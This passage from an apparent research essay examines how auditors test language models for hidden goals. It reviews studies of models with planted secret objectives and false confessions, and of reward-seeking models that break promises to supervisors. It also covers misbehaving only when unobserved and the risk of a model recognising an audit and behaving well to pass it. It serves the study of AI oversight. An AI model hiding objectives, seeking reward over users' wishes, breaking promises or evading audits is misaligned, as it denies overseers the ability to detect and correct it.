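The second row makes sense, because a model that has just written that it always boxes its answers will tend to do so. The sentence in the third row doesn't mention boxes, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for its effect. Other irrelevant sentences produced rates from 21.5% to 62.5%. An experimenter who saw only the 62.5% might easily have concluded that the model aims to box everything.

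Evidence from inside these models is suggestive too. In the replication, one internal feature became active when the model exploited several different biases, and also when it processed the original documents. We would expect this if the biases shared an objective, but the researchers only read the feature and did not edit it. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that picks out words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate", each tied to one of the planted biases. Such a list helps an auditor find the biases, but one objective or 52 habits could equally produce it.

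*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tests an edit on two models, each with three planted objectives, one of which was to promote an invented brand of mousse. Suppressing the relevant feature reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. This shows that the behaviour depended on the feature, but the same edit would also have removed a mere habit of mentioning the mousse. A more informative test would be to edit in a different brand and see whether the model found suitable ways to promote it.

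### Error rates depend on how the known system was made

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what had been planted. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best additional tool.

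Those averages combine very different results for different types of model. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger kind. A test's false-negative rate therefore depends on the type of system being tested, and nobody knows which type most resembles a model that picked up an objective by accident.

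False positives are easy to overlook in such studies. One of the AuditBench tools edits activations in a direction associated with honesty. The edited models often admitted to misbehaviour that nobody had planted, and the investigator followed these false leads and did worse than with no tool. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, measured this kind of error. They trained ordinary models on the outputs of AuditBench models and found that the new models confessed to the planted behaviours more readily than the originals. They then repeated the procedure with outputs from a model that had no planted behaviour. When asked outright, the model trained on those outputs confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time, but to self-promotion and to seeking an emotional bond 16.5% of the time. Most of these false confessions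 came from the question itself, because a model under pressure to name a hidden goal tends to make one up.

A confession of self-promotion is therefore much weaker evidence than a confession of loyalty to Russia. Students of the model trained to promote itself confessed 97% of the time, only about six times the rate for the innocent student.

A model may also fail to learn the objective it is labelled with. Before testing a new method on AuditBench models, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked which models clearly showed their planted behaviour and kept seven. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend also checking that the behaviour disappears when its trigger is removed. They planted a bias toward diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis. A model that gave everyone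 this diagnosis would seem to have the bias if it were tested only on women, but it would have learned a stable action rather than the intended bias.

Planting a behaviour can damage a model in other ways. When Wang and colleagues used a gentler method to retrain 80 of the *Pando* models with the same decision rules, the models recovered some of their general ability. One tool for reading activations tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most. The tool's earlier failures may therefore have been due more to the damage than to the tool itself.

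Another reason for caution about all of these figures is that, as Prasanna and colleagues point out, no existing planted model reliably recognises an audit and behaves well on purpose to get through it. A test could have a low error rate on every model in AuditBench and still miss a model that does this.

### A goal test that failed its first check

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues designed a test for *reward-seeking*, which means acting on beliefs about what the *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to do what its users want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the researchers therefore change the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and what users want. They train the model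 on invented documents, partly because it might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or recognise a test.

To check the method, three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b were trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The documents then described the preferences of one of these parties in harmless matters of coding style, such as the choice between two equivalent ways to build a list.

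The first version of the test, which changed beliefs about one party at a time, failed because each copy adapted its style by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described. The copies' reasoning explains this. For example, when the copy that served OpenAI's leadership learned that an EU law required a certain style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. Without the three copies whose objectives were known, the researchers could have interpreted a strong response to the grader's preferences as reward-seeking.

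The second version sets two parties against each other and then swaps their tastes. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

(rate of f when the grader wants f and users want the other) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader wants the other)

For the copy trained to please the grader, this difference was 81 percentage points on short programming tasks. For averages across several styles, Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, which keep differences comparable when a rate is near 0 or 100%. The copy favoured the party it had been trained to please in 33 of the 36 average comparisons, which came from three copies, four sets of tasks and three rival parties.

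The three exceptions all involved the copy that served users, which leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute them to the copy rather than the test, because the original model already favoured the grader and this copy had learned its role least well. They may be right, since training had moved the copy toward users. But a researcher who always blames the label when a test disagrees with it will never find an error in the test. Three copies of one model are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

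They then applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish without it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after it was given documents in which the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% when those preferences were swapped. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. A fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises would not produce the late version's difference.

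### A perfect score on thirty runs

*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) reports 100% accuracy for the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol, a test meant to distinguish agents that value survival as an end from agents that survive only to collect more reward. Altman built both kinds on a 10 by 10 grid with a goal square and a shutdown trap, recorded 30 runs of each, and fitted a small statistical model to the recordings. An agent counts as valuing survival as an end if the fitted model meets four criteria, including that its main patterns stay stable when noise is added. Two filters then reject agents that merely move in cycles.

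Even taken at face value, no errors in 30 independent runs is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%, because

0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05

The test was much less accurate on harder cases. It wrongly flagged 40% of control agents designed to behave in highly varied ways, and between 40% and 75% of agents that mimicked survival-seeking. Suppose 20 agents out of 100 value survival for its own sake and the other 80 resemble the varied controls. The test would flag all 20 survival-valuing agents and 32 of the others, so only about 38% of its positive results would be correct.

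The central criterion also has a problem in its mathematics. It is supposed to measure how tightly two halves of the fitted model's hidden units are tied together, which Altman expects to be greater when survival is an end. The formula for the units' energy is

H(v) = −Σⱼ aⱼ(v)hⱼ − Γ Σⱼ σⱼˣ

where v is the recorded input, hⱼ is the state of unit j, aⱼ(v) is how hard the input pushes that unit, and the last sum lets each unit flip with strength Γ. Every term involves a single unit. With no term linking one unit to another, the units are independent once the input is given, and there is nothing to tie the halves together. What the criterion measures is then just how random the units in one half are, added up. That might still differ between the two kinds of agent, but not for the reason Altman gives.

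The numbers also don't carry over well from one experiment to the next. The criterion's threshold is 1.97, but when Altman varied the weight of survival in the agents' objectives, those with survival as their only objective averaged 0.84. When he moved the test to a one-dimensional corridor, every kind of agent averaged above 2.2, including those that moved at random, and the difference between the two main kinds was slightly in the wrong direction. A rerun of the main experiment under nominally the same settings gave a difference of 0.577 instead of 0.381. Altman reports most of these failures and doesn't consider the test ready for use.

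The test does not determine whether an agent has a goal. Both of the main kinds of agent pursue something by design, so a negative result would not mean that an agent runs on a fixed pattern. The controls include agents that move in cycles, but none that follow a reactive rule like R. The noise criterion is no substitute for intervening on the agent, since it concerns only the stability of a model fitted to recordings.

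### How much five passes are worth

Agreement between channels can make up for the weakness of single tests, but how far it does so depends on why the tests agree. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a policy has a 0.2 chance of having a goal before any tests. A policy with a goal passes each test with probability 0.9, and one with a fixed pattern passes with probability 0.3. If the tests are independent, then after n passes

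odds of a goal = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.3)ⁿ

Each pass triples the odds. Five passes take them from 0.25 to about 61, which is a probability of 0.98.

This calculation depends mainly on the assumption that the tests are independent. A pass rate of 0.3 for patterns could mean that every pattern has an independent 30% chance of passing each test, in which case hardly any would pass all five. It could also mean that 30% of patterns are robust enough to pass every test and the rest pass none. R passes the tests with a shift, a wall and a wasted move for the same reason, which is that the goal is in the corner where its rule ends up anyway. If a single cause also settles all five results for policies with a goal, the five passes provide no more evidence than one.

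| Illustrative case | Factor by which the odds rise | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent passes | 243 | 0.98 |
| Five passes with one shared cause | 3 | 0.43 |
| Five independent passes, but training covered the disturbances, so a pattern passes each with probability 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| One pass on a test that a pattern passes with probability 0.05 | 18 | 0.82 |

In the third case, five passes in a row barely change the estimate. It would take 51 such passes to have the same effect as the single pass in the last row.

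Kane and colleagues provide a real example of tests that share a cause. They trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer, along with five matched controls that never learned to misbehave. Ten different prompting tricks drew out misbehaviour at indistinguishable rates from the models trained to misbehave and the controls. These ten negative results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because every trick tried to make the model misbehave without the cue it had been trained on.

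Kane and colleagues then tried a method that works differently, training each model on blatant examples of the misbehaviour while allowing only 5% of its parameters to change. All five models with planted misbehaviour picked it up more strongly than their controls, apparently because it was already partly there. They suggest combining methods that work by different mechanisms, but they haven't yet compared theirs with others in a realistic audit.

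### Choosing the disturbances and the channels

The calculation implies that tests should use disturbances that were absent from training. If an agent was trained with coins in random places, its reaching a moved coin reveals little about whether it has an internal goal. Outsiders rarely have the training record of a commercial language model, so they usually can't check which disturbances were absent, but they can invent situations too odd or too recent to have been included.

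It also helps to choose channels that would mislead for different reasons. Moving an object and pushing the agent both reach a policy through the same camera image, so a policy that just steps toward green can pass both tests. An activation edit is more likely to mislead by pushing the network into an unnatural state, which doesn't affect whether the policy follows a moved object. If a policy goes competently to a new target both after an object is moved and after an activation edit, one flaw is unlikely to explain both results.

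Researchers can check how independent two tests are by running both on systems with known objectives. If the tests are independent and 30% of the systems pass each one, about 9% should pass both. If nearly 30% pass both, the second test adds almost no information. Researchers usually publish a separate error rate for each test, which doesn't show how many systems pass both.

Most importantly, the rival pattern should predict a different result on at least one test. Researchers should therefore describe the rival before testing, in enough detail to derive a prediction from it. "It goes right until something stops it" is detailed enough, because it predicts exactly where R will end up when the goal moves, while "it may just be a habit" is too vague to predict anything. Højmark and colleagues' first test did not meet this requirement, because a model that served users might also adopt the grader's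 style if it assumed that users shared the grader's taste. Giving users and the grader opposite tastes made the predictions differ.

### When a system fails

A failed test is evidence against a goal only to the extent that the system could have passed it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention the extreme case of a stone that craves cheese, which would fail every test for that craving.

With the same illustrative numbers, one failure lowers the probability of a goal from 0.2 to 0.03, because a capable system with a goal fails only a tenth of the time. Now suppose there is an even chance that the system lacks the ability the test requires, and that without it a system with a goal passes no more often than a pattern does. A system with a goal then fails with probability

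0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4

and the probability of a goal falls only to 0.125. If the system certainly lacks the ability, it stays at 0.2.

In their tower-building tasks, Everitt and colleagues measured each language model's abilities separately from its goal-directedness. They still had to leave out runs in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. They also gave up on testing models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Scoring such a run as a lack of goal-directedness would have mistaken a problem with the task's format for the lack of a goal to build the tower.

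Testing with unfamiliar disturbances makes this problem worse, since a system is more likely to lack the skill for a situation it has never encountered. The remedy is to pair each test with an ability check that needs the same skill but leaves the target where it was in training. If an agent gets round a new wall to reach the target in its usual place, but ignores the target when it is somewhere else behind a similar wall, its failure has to do with where the target is. R can't get round a wall at (5,3) even with the goal in its usual corner, so its failure at a similar wall with the goal elsewhere would be little evidence of what it was pursuing.
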